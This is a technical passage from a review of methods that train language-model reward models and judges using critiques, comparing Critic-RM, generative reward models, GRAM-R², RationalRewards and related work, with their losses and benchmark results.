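The same model then improves the remaining critiques in one of two ways. In the "ranked" version, it grades the critiques and keeps the best two for each response. In the "summarised" version, it merges the ten critiques into new ones, which tends to keep points that several critiques share and drop mistakes that appear in only one.

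The filter is most likely to remove the pairs that could correct the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly treats grapes as safe for dogs, it will probably grade the wrong answer higher, and the filter will drop the pair. Still, accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues skipped the filter and left the bad critiques in, most of all on Chat Hard.

Yu and colleagues derive their loss by treating the critiques $z_A$ and $z_B$ as hidden variables. An ideal critic would write them with probability $p^*$, which nobody can compute, so the model's own critic $q$ takes its place. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the label:

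$$\log P(A \succ B \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(A \succ B \mid x, z_A, z_B)\big] - \text{KL}(q_A \,\|\, p^*_A) - \text{KL}(q_B \,\|\, p^*_B).$$

The expectation rewards correct scores given the critiques. The KL terms measure how far the model's critiques of each response are from the ideal ones, with the filtered critiques standing in for the ideal. Before training, Yu and colleagues swap the two distributions inside each KL term, because the original order can make a model's output collapse into a few repeated phrasings. After the swap, each term reduces to the ordinary next-token loss on the filtered critiques. But the bound no longer justifies the resulting loss, so the derivation motivates combining the two objectives more than it proves that this is the right way to do it.

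The two objectives also need different amounts of training. A model goes on learning from varied critiques for several passes through the data, while the score tends to overfit after one. Yu and colleagues therefore shift the weight during training:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the first pass} \\ 1 - 0.9\,s & \text{in the second pass,} \end{cases}$$

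where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 over the second pass. The model spends its first pass purely on critiques. By the end of the second, 90% of the weight is on the score. A constant weight gave worse results, and so did training the score first.

This method still has some mismatch between training and use. The score layer is trained on critiques that passed the filter, so most of them favor the right response, but the critiques the model writes for new responses are unfiltered. By the reasoning above, the score layer should give critiques somewhat too much weight. The mismatch is probably smaller than in *MM-RLHF*, because the filtered critiques come from the same starting model.

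### The methods on equal terms

Yu and colleagues also trained a scalar model and rebuilt two earlier methods with the same starting model and preference data. The data combined public human preferences, including HelpSteer2, with synthetic pairs for mathematics and safety. In the mathematics pairs, the preferred solution reached the correct answer. CrossEval, in the last column, is an out-of-distribution test with 1,181 pairs on tasks such as coding, reasoning and tool use.

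| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench, averaging 32 critiques | CrossEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no critiques | 86.4 | | 70.1 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 87.3 | | |
| Ankner and colleagues' method | 87.6 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| Critic-RM, summarised | 89.6 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| Critic-RM, ranked | 90.5 | 91.0 | 74.7 |

Critic-RM beat the scalar model by 3.2 and 4.1 points. (The paper's figure of 3.7% to 4.7% is the relative increase.) In the same comparison, Ankner and colleagues' method beat the scalar model by 1.2 points, down from 5.84 in their own 70B experiment. One reason may be that the scalar model in the Critic-RM paper started from an instruction-tuned model and scored 86.4 on RewardBench, compared with about 77 for Ankner and colleagues' scalar model, so there was less room for improvement. Another may be that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than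 the ones they compare it with.

Safety accounts for most of Critic-RM's gain. Accuracy on safety rose from 83.8% to more than 94%, while accuracy on reasoning rose by 1 to 3 points and accuracy on Chat fell slightly for both versions. Yu and colleagues' instructions for writing safety critiques include an explicit rule that the better response should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The scalar model receives only the prompt and the response, so it has to learn this rule from the labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from including the rule in the instructions.

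The results on CrossEval are harder to explain this way. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, used as a judge with no further training, scored 71.8 there, slightly above the scalar model built from it, which scored 70.1. Critic-RM scored 73.0 and 74.7. The margin of error with this many pairs is about 2.6 points, so only the 4.6-point gain over the scalar model is fairly clear. Critic-RM also led by 1 to 3 points on two other out-of-distribution tests, one of answers to open-ended questions and one of Reddit posts.

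Yu and colleagues also found a spurious cue in RewardBench's mathematics questions. People wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and the two sets of solutions mark the final answer differently. When the researchers gave the wrong solutions the same format as the correct ones, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM each lost less than a percentage point. This suggests that the scalar model relied partly on the format, though the test covered only one cue in one set of questions.

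### Averaging over several critiques

A model that writes its own critiques can write several for the same response. Each will be a little different, and so will the score that follows from it. Ankner and colleagues proposed averaging them:

$$\bar{r}(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x, y, \hat{c}_i).$$

Averaging the scores from sixteen critiques helps if the critiques make unrelated mistakes, since these partly cancel out. If the model doesn't know that grapes are poisonous to dogs, all sixteen critiques will probably miss it, and averaging won't correct the error.

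Ankner and colleagues used up to 16 critiques per response and found gains only on the reasoning part of RewardBench, of 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. They found no gain in choosing responses for Arena Hard. When they sorted the 8B model's reasoning results by response length, accuracy improved steadily with more critiques only for responses of one or two sentences. For longer responses, it began to fall after eight critiques. They used the number of sentences as a crude stand-in for the number of reasoning steps.

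Yu and colleagues saw slightly larger gains with 32 critiques, 0.5 to 0.9 points on RewardBench as a whole. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging lowered accuracy, and attributed this to the occasional inaccurate critique. Teacher forcing may have made this worse, because a score layer trained without bad critiques can give one an extreme score, which can shift the average.

The computation needed to score a response rises in proportion to the number of critiques. The critiques that Ankner and colleagues print are around 300 words long, so averaging the scores from 16 of them means writing nearly 5,000 words to score one response. A second critique rarely helps nearly as much as the first.

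## Critiques as a training-only target

To use critiques only as a training target, developers keep the language model's text output layer alongside the new score layer and train the two together. Afterwards they discard the text layer, so the finished model outputs only a score.

For one preference pair, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{y} \sum_t \log p\big(c^{y}_t \mid x, y, c^{y}_{<t}\big),$$

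where $y$ runs over the two responses and $c^{y}$ is the critique of response $y$. Unlike in the joint losses of the previous section, the score $r(x, y)$ does not have the critique among its inputs.

The critique loss will dominate training unless developers make its weight $\lambda$ small or average the loss over tokens. A model that can't yet tell the responses apart has a preference loss of 0.69, while two critiques of 100 tokens each, at a loss of 2 per token, have a total loss of 400.

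### How an unseen critique can change the score

Language models of this kind use causal attention, so the internal state at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In training, the prompt comes first, then the response, then the critique. The score layer reads the state at the last token of the response, which in the grapes example is the end of "Yes, a few grapes make a healthy treat." The critique's words "grapes can poison dogs" come later, so the score can't draw on them. The score therefore has the same inputs in training and at test time. If developers put the critique before the score, the model would learn to rely on text that is missing at test time.

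The critique can therefore affect the score only through the shared weights. To predict "poison" in the critique, the model attends back to the response, and training adjusts the weights that process the response to produce information that helps with that prediction. The same weights produce the state that the score layer takes as input.

HelpSteer3's longer critiques suit this layout because each covers one response. A justification that compares responses A and B has to come after both, so a score read at the end of B would also depend on A. Developers can avoid this by putting the comparison in a separate training sequence, so that it affects the scores only through the model's weights.

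The method might help because predicting the word "poison" in a critique requires knowing about grapes and dogs. If the critique loss keeps that knowledge active while the network adapts to its new task, the score layer can use it.

But the state at the last response token may not represent the error. The model can attend to "healthy treat" while it predicts the critique, and identify the mistake only then. Even if the state does represent the error, the score layer may keep relying on bullet points, which fit the labels just as well. The two tasks can also compete for capacity, especially in a small network, so that the critiques improve while the ranking gets worse.

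Outside preference learning, Hsieh and colleagues used a similar design in *Distilling step-by-step* (2023). They trained small models to give either an answer or a larger model's rationale for it, depending on a prefix in the input, and asked only for the answer at test time. Their answers and rationales were both text, whereas a reward model produces its score through a separate output layer, so there is less reason to expect scoring and writing critiques to share features.

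### Predicting the response instead of a critique

The closest experiment with a scalar reward model uses a different text target. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, train the text layer to predict the chosen response itself. Their concern is that a new score layer starts with random weights, and that the large early corrections can damage what the network learned in pretraining. The loss is

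$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For a response of ordinary length, $\log p$ is a large negative number and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is almost exactly $\beta$ times the usual next-token loss. The text therefore has an effective weight of only about 0.001 per unit of summed loss.

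Yang and colleagues motivate this with a reward model that has to hold up against an adversarial policy $\pi$:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big) \Big\}.$$

The best such policy has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. Substituting it and centring the rewards on the chosen responses turns the second term into a loss for predicting those responses with $\pi^*$. Computing $\pi^*$ would require a sum over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues replace it with an ordinary text layer that shares the network's hidden states. The derivation then no longer guarantees anything about the score, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

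They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different amounts of Unified-Feedback, a large public preference collection. The first accuracy column below uses held-out pairs from the same collection. The other two use out-of-distribution tests. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench has human preferences between chatbot answers. They trained only the score layer of the "frozen" model.

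| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | scalar | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | scalar with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | scalar | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | scalar with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | scalar | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
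| | scalar with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the whole network gave worse results on HHH-Alignment than leaving it frozen, which supports the idea that preference training can destroy useful features. With the text loss added, the fully trained network did better than the frozen one. The text loss also helped more on HHH-Alignment than on familiar data at every size.

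Two other text losses, which also lower the probability of the rejected response, helped less with 40,000 pairs. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from preserving features rather than extracting more information about preferences.

Other ways of limiting overfitting can produce part of the same gain. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, the text loss raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 78.3. More than half of that gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions, raised reasoning accuracy to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on safety.

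Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward models stay reliable when a policy optimises against them. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained reward models on a smaller set of 20,000 of its labels, and used these to pick the best of up to 405 responses. For the 7B models, the gold score of the chosen responses rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. When policies were trained with PPO against the ordinary reward models, their gold scores began to fall early while the scores from those reward models kept rising. With the text loss, both scores rose together, and the advantage remained when they flipped a quarter of the training labels. However, the gold model was a Mistral 7B model trained on Unified-Feedback, so these results measure agreement with a closely related model rather than with people.

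Adding a text loss on responses can clearly improve a scalar reward model without extra compute per judgement. But responses contain no reasons, so a critique loss would have to improve the model more than a response loss does to show that the reasons matter.

### Adding rationales to direct preference training

Rationales do serve as a training-only target in Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, but the model they train is a policy. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. DPO treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward,

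$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. To include a rationale $c$, Just and colleagues split the joint probability of label and rationale into the probability of the label and the probability of the rationale given the label. Taking logarithms gives the usual DPO loss plus one new term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat{r}(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big) - \lambda \log \pi\big(c \mid x, y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

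For the second term, the policy is given both responses and the winner, and learns to produce the explanation. Because these critiques are label-conditioned, the model can learn to explain a verdict without learning to reach it.

The main experiments used a 7B Mistral model, which also wrote the rationales, and up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers on 512 test prompts. On Orca, plain DPO levelled off after 9,000 pairs, at a win rate of about 60% against the model it started from. With rationales, the policy reached 60% after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. In direct comparisons with a fully trained DPO model, the model trained with rationales won more often than it lost after 1,000 pairs, and won over 60% of the time with more data. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO got worse as the data grew, probably because the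 preferred responses are longer and the policy learned to write longer answers.

The threefold saving is in preference pairs, not computation, because the policy also has to train on every rationale. The saving still matters when people label the pairs and a model writes the rationales at almost no cost. Rationales also helped ORPO, a related method that needs no reference policy. The version with rationales won 55% of comparisons and lost 43%.

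Some of the advantage may come from brevity. On Orca, the plain DPO model's answers were more than five times as long as the rationale-trained model's, and GPT-4o was told to pick the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" response. Brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rationales still improved on DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, which can correct for length. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was also higher with rationales, by 0.8 points after training on Orca and 1.6 after training on UltraFeedback.

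The rationales also suggest that part of what the policy learns is style. Just and colleagues compared general rationales with detailed ones that refer to specifics of the prompt and response, and the policy learned faster from the general ones. In all three general rationales they print, the reasons given are that the winner sticks to the question and the loser includes unnecessary material. For a question about which organs secrete hormones, the general rationale is that the losing response has too much detail, while the detailed rationale is that it doesn't name any hormones. At least one of these must be wrong, and both came from a model that had been told which response won. A general push towards short answers can help a policy, but a reward model that learned to prefer them would have acquired a new spurious cue.

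The results varied by model. Across values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, Zephyr 7B trained on detailed rationales won only 48% to 51% of comparisons with DPO, while the two other Mistral-based setups won 55% to 66%. Changing $\lambda$ made little consistent difference.

Just and colleagues also trained a policy on shuffled rationales, each attached to the wrong pair. It won less than 1% of comparisons with the policy trained on the correct ones. A policy trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%. Bad rationales evidently harm a policy, but a policy uses the same output layer for rationales and answers, so training on irrelevant text may have ruined its writing. The comparison also leaves out plain DPO, so it doesn't show how far the shuffled version fell below the ordinary method.

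Their theoretical argument does not carry over to this setting either. Let $Z$ be the label, $S$ the prompt and responses, $\theta$ the learned weights, $n$ the number of examples and $s$ the spread of the loss. The gap between training and test error is then at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta\big)} \;\text{ with rationales,} \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta;S \mid Z)\big)} \;\text{ without.}$$

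Here $I$ is the information that the weights retain, $\delta$ limits what the model learns from the responses beyond the label and rationale, and $\eta$ limits how unpredictable the rationale is given the label. The first bound assumes that the model reads the rationale when it predicts the preference, which a model trained with a training-only method does not do. The bound is also tightest when $\eta$ is near zero, where the rationale adds almost nothing to the label. By this measure, "Grapes can poison dogs" is a poor rationale because it is hard to guess from "A won".

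### The comparison that would settle it

None of these experiments trains a scalar reward model on critiques and then has it score responses without them. Yang and colleagues use no critiques. Just and colleagues report no accuracy for the reward implied by their policy, although they could compute it on held-out pairs without generating text. Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues combine a critique loss with a preference loss, but their score layers take a critique as input at test time. Removing the critique from the finished models would not be a fair test, because the score layers were never trained without one.

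A direct test would train four scalar models from the same starting point on the same HelpSteer3 pairs, all reading the score at the last response token:

| Text target in training | What the model would test |
|---|---|
| None | The ordinary scalar baseline |
| The chosen response | Whether any relevant text protects useful features |
| A critique of some other response | Whether practice at writing critiques is enough |
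| The response's own critique | Whether the reasons themselves add anything |

The last model would have to clearly outperform all three others to show that the reasons improve the score. HelpSteer3's longer critiques are a good choice because they don't just restate the preference label. A fifth model that writes a critique before scoring would show how much of the benefit is lost by leaving out the critique at test time.

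Researchers would need to tune $\lambda$ separately for each target and repeat the training with several random seeds and different amounts of data. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench would test whether critiques reduce reliance on style. The test sets also need to be large. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy with 80% power takes about 2,000 pairs, before allowing for variation between training runs.

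If the critiques made no difference, researchers could help explain why by training a simple classifier on the state at the last response token to predict whether the critique mentions a factual error. If the classifier succeeded, the state would contain the information but the score layer would not be using it. If it failed, the model would probably be finding the error only once it starts on the critique.

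## Judges trained to write critiques by imitation and preference learning

A language model can judge two responses without a score layer. Developers ask it which response is better and compare the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained several judges this way, all from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The simplest learns only to produce the labelled verdict $l$:

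$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\log \pi(l \mid x, A, B).$$

Even before training, the model judged much better when it wrote a critique first. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it picked the preferred response 52.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 67.8% of the time when Mahan and colleagues took the majority verdict of 32 critiques.

Training a policy usually requires a number rather than a verdict. If $p$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a fixed reference response, the Bradley–Terry model gives

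$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Once a judge has written a critique, its verdict is usually settled, so the probability of the verdict token is close to 0 or 1. Developers can get a more useful $p$ by sampling many critiques and counting the verdicts. If 26 of 32 favour $y$, $p$ is 0.81 and the difference is about 1.47.

### Copying a stronger judge

The most direct way to teach a judge to write critiques is to have it imitate existing ones. The loss covers the critique $c$ and the verdict that follows it:

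$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} = -\log \pi(c \mid x, A, B) - \log \pi(l \mid x, A, B, c).$$

Prometheus and Auto-J, two 13-billion-parameter judges from 2023, popularised this approach. Both used GPT-4 as the teacher. Prometheus, by Kim, Shin and colleagues, grades one response from 1 to 5 against a user-supplied rubric. Its 100,000 training examples cover about 1,000 rubrics. For each example, GPT-4 received a score and wrote a response that deserved it, along with matching feedback. On 45 custom rubrics, Prometheus's grades correlated with human graders' at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's. But Prometheus also receives a reference answer, which few reward models have when they score a policy's outputs.

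Li, Sun and colleagues trained Auto-J to critique one response or compare two. They used about 3,400 comparisons and fewer than 1,000 single-response critiques, all written by GPT-4 and covering 58 kinds of request. They included each comparison in both orders so that a response's position would not predict the verdict.

### Learning from the model's own judgements

Mahan and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a stronger teacher, so they adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which trains a model on its own successful reasoning. They split the preference data into three parts, one for each round of training. In each round, the latest model judged that round's pairs, and the researchers kept the critiques that led to the labelled verdict. They then trained the model on these critiques with the imitation loss.

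This filter is weak when there are only two verdicts. Suppose a judge with 67.8% accuracy recognises the better response in some pairs and guesses in the rest. It would recognise the better response in about 36% of pairs and guess correctly in another 32%, so nearly half the critiques that pass the filter would come from lucky guesses. Like Critic-RM's filter, this one also tends to drop the pairs that the judge most needs to learn from.

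A second version also uses the failures. It pairs a critique and verdict that match the label, $(c^+, l^+)$, with a pair that doesn't, $(c^-, l^-)$, and applies DPO to the judgements:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c^+, l^+ \mid x, A, B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+, l^+ \mid x, A, B)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(c^-, l^- \mid x, A, B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^-, l^- \mid x, A, B)}\right).$$

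The loss falls as the successful judgement becomes more likely relative to the failed one. Wording that appears equally in both has little effect, whereas plain imitation would reinforce it.

Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraFeedback, which covers everyday requests, and on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. These are their accuracies, in per cent, by majority vote over 32 critiques:

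| Training data | Method | Held-out pairs, round 1 | Held-out pairs, round 3 | RewardBench, round 1 | RewardBench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Filtered imitation | 68.6 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| | DPO | 71.3 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| | Label-conditioned imitation | 73.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| UltraInteract | Filtered imitation | 75.0 | 80.1 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| | DPO | 86.5 | 90.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
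| | Label-conditioned imitation | 85.1 | 90.8 | 68.6 | 58.2 |

Filtered imitation on UltraFeedback barely changed the judge's accuracy. On UltraInteract it raised accuracy, but DPO raised it twice as much, from 68.8% before training to 90.2%.

On familiar data, the DPO judge matched a scalar model on UltraFeedback, at about 74%, and trailed it on UltraInteract, where the scalar model scored about 94%. But the scalar model trained on UltraInteract did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the DPO judge scored 87.2%. The untrained judge scored 76.6% on the same questions, so the judge already had much of its advantage over the scalar model before training.

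Some of the advantage also comes from the 32 votes, since the critiques made a clear difference on RewardBench only when the judge wrote many of them. With a single critique, the UltraFeedback DPO judge scored 79.2%, almost the same as the 78.9% of the judge trained to give only a verdict.

### Explaining a label after the fact

Label-conditioned critiques can cover pairs that a filter would discard. Mahan and colleagues told a model which response had won, asked it to explain why, and trained a judge to produce the explanation and verdict without being told the winner. This judge matched the DPO judge on data similar to its training data, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell in every round. After training on UltraInteract, its accuracy ended well below that of the untrained model.

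One problem is that the explanation starts from information the judge won't have. If $q$ is the model that sees the label, a judge that imitates it perfectly writes critiques with probability

$$P(c \mid x, A, B) = \sum_{l} P(l \mid x, A, B)\; q(c \mid x, A, B, l).$$

This is the same as choosing a verdict first and then justifying it. When critiques favour the winner from the first sentence, writing one gives the judge little chance to correct a wrong initial verdict. The voting results fit this explanation. On RewardBench, using 32 critiques instead of one raised the UltraInteract DPO judge's score from 74.4% to 79.2%, but left the label-conditioned judge's at 58.2%. The label-conditioned judge probably reached the same verdict in almost every critique of a given comparison, whether or not that verdict was right.

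Mahan and colleagues suspect instead that the cause was training the judge on critiques unlike those it would write itself. In a related experiment, they trained the judge on filtered critiques from other models in the first round and on its own in the next two. GPT-4's critiques lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback to 62.9%, and two rounds of the judge's own raised it to 71.7%. This supports their explanation, but the results with Llama 3.1 70B do not. After the first round, on Llama's critiques, the judge still scored 77.1% on RewardBench, but its score fell to 63.4% when it trained on the judge's own critiques.

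A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which was 20 times as high for the label-conditioned judge as for the other judges. This could have helped it fit the training data while erasing skills it needed elsewhere, regardless of what the critiques contained.

### Adding critiques to a million labels

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) also used label-conditioned critiques in *GRAM-R²*, but trained a separate model, the preference-proving model, to write them. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples to produce the human critique from the responses and the label. They expect this step to need relatively little annotated data because explaining a known preference is easier than predicting one.

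The preference-proving model writes several candidate explanations for each new pair, and the researchers rank them by

$$\text{Score}(c) = -\frac{\log \pi_\psi(c \mid x, A, B, l)}{\log \pi_\psi(c)}.$$

The score is at most zero, and higher is better. A good explanation should be likely given the pair but unlikely without it. For the grapes pair, "Grapes can poison dogs" might have a log-probability of −20 given the pair and −60 without it, which gives a score of −0.33. "A is clearer and more helpful" might have log-probabilities of −15 and −20, which gives a score of −0.75. The ranking therefore penalises generic praise. It doesn't check facts, so a specific but false claim about grapes could score just as well.

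The full procedure has four steps:

1. The preference-proving model adds explanations to a million labelled pairs from public datasets.
2. The judge, a Llama model with 8 or 3 billion parameters, learns from these with the imitation loss.
3. In each of three rounds, the judge labels another 500,000 pairs by majority vote. The researchers drop labels with low confidence, the preference-proving model explains the others, and the judge trains on the enlarged set.
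4. The judge trains once more on HelpSteer3's human critiques.

The third step can expand the data without new annotation, but it can also preserve the judge's errors. If the judge is confidently wrong about grapes, its label passes the vote and the confidence threshold, and the preference-proving model then writes an explanation supporting it. Rules remove examples whose explanations are too long, badly structured or missing, but they can't detect a wrong label.

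Wang and colleagues compare GRAM-R² with a scalar model and an ordinary generative model trained on the same labelled preferences:

| Size | Model | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Scalar | 70.2 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| | Generative | 74.8 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| | GRAM-R² | 76.0 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| 3B | Scalar | 70.5 | 70.6 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
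| | Generative | 72.3 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| | GRAM-R² | 74.4 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 80.3 |

The 8B model scores 9.7 points higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench and 6.5 points higher than the generative one. (The paper's headline gains of 10.1 and 6.9 points use the majority of 16 votes.) Its lead over the generative model is 8.7 points in mathematics but only 1.2 in chat.

These gains can't be credited to critiques alone, because GRAM-R² also had 1.5 million extra pairs and explanations from a larger model of a different family. A fairer baseline would be trained on the same extra pairs with the same predicted labels, but without the explanations.

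The RM-Bench result also needs replication. Li and colleagues tested the released 3B model and measured 64.2% on RM-Bench, almost 20 points below the published figure. They gave no reason for the difference. Their general procedure is unlikely to be the cause, because they measured 81.1% for another judge, RM-R1-14B, close to the 81.5% listed in the GRAM-R² paper. The released model may need different instructions, or it may differ from the one in the paper.

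### Checking that a critique supports its label

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, apply a similar idea to image generation and editing. They started with 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of images made from text descriptions, all labelled by preference but without reasons. Their procedure, PARROT, has three phases:

1. A 32-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-VL, sees both images and the label. It compares the images on up to four qualities, such as how well they follow the request, and scores each quality from 1 to 4.
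2. The teacher receives its critique again without the label and has to say which image won. About 72% of the critiques lead back to the right label, and the researchers discard the rest.
3. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the remaining critiques without seeing the label.

The procedure follows from a lower bound on the log-probability of the label, much like the one behind Critic-RM:

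$$\log P(l \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(l \mid x, c)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(c \mid x, l) \,\|\, P(c \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ now includes both images. The filter aims to raise the first term. Training the student reduces the second, which measures how hard the teacher's critiques are to predict without the label. But if the teacher's reasons depend on details the student can't recognise, this term stays large however long the student trains.

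The filter is also less demanding than the bound suggests. Wang and colleagues say it rejects hallucinations, and give "Image B has distorted text" as an example of a claim that might not match the image. However, the instructions they print for this phase contain the user's request and the critique but not the images, so the teacher can check only whether the critique favours the labelled winner. If A is the labelled winner, an invented complaint about distorted text in B would help the critique pass.

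Even so, the student improved considerably. A plain average of the five accuracies that the paper reports, covering image generation and editing, gives:

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8B model, untrained | 55.6 |
| 8B model, imitating the teacher without preference labels | 60.4 |
| 8B model, trained with PARROT | 70.1 |
| 32B teacher, untrained | 67.8 |

The student outperformed its teacher, which it could hardly have done by copying the teacher's verdicts. Wang and colleagues credit PARROT's critiques for the gap of almost 10 points between the two trained students. But PARROT's student also learns from 80,000 human preferences that the other student never receives. They could have separated the two effects by letting the teacher judge freely and keeping only the critiques that agreed with the labels.

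Training an image generator also requires scoring images one at a time. The teacher therefore critiques each image separately, using the comparison as a hint, and the student trains on these critiques too. On a test of following text descriptions, reinforcement learning with the student's scores raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev from 61.0 to 70.3. The 32B teacher's scores raised it to 66.5, while a scalar reward lowered it to 60.1. The scalar reward wasn't trained on the same 80,000 pairs, so comparing it with the student doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. The comparison with the larger teacher is better evidence that training on preferences makes critiques more useful as rewards.

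### What 12,000 human critiques taught two judges

Li and colleagues ran a simpler test of imitation as a baseline for EnGRICH. They trained two models for three passes on about 12,000 HelpSteer3 examples, each with a human critique followed by the preferred choice. They also trained DPO judges on pairs of right and wrong judgements sampled from the untrained models. The last four tests in the table cover varied skills, instruction following, stories and general writing.

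| Test | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Imitation | DPO | Gemma3-12B, untrained | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 52.3 | 46.2 | 60.0 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
| RM-Bench | 69.9 | 65.1 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 66.5 | 69.8 |
| SCAN-HPD | 75.7 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| HREF-HA | 52.1 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
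| LitBench | 62.8 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 69.3 |
| WQ-Arena | 55.5 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| Mean | 62.91 | 61.41 | 65.83 | 63.10 | 65.20 | 66.86 |

Imitation training lowered Qwen's mean score by 1.5 points and raised Gemma's by 2.1. Qwen barely improved even on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, which come from the same collection as its training data. Both models got worse at judging stories.

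DPO did better for both models, but it had more varied data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from DPO itself. The DPO judgements came from a mixture of 60,000 pairs that also included mathematics, safety and stories. A pair could be used only if the untrained model gave both right and wrong verdicts on it in eight attempts, which left 24,729 pairs for Qwen and 18,900 for Gemma.

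Imitation may work poorly partly because the loss gives most of its weight to style. In a critique of 50 tokens followed by a one-token verdict, the verdict is 2% of the text. HelpSteer3's justifications make this worse because they open with the verdict. Unless Li and colleagues removed these openings, the judge learned to write the verdict before the reasons, so the reasons couldn't improve the verdict. GRAM-R² avoids this by putting its assessment of each response before the comparison and conclusion.

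Human critiques can also contain facts that the model can't check. An annotator who writes that a code library lacks a certain function may have looked it up. A small model that has no accurate information about the library can still learn to make such claims confidently, and will then make them about libraries that do have the function. A larger model is more likely to have stored the relevant facts, which might be one reason Gemma gained more than Qwen. But the two models come from different families, so the difference in gains may have nothing to do with size.

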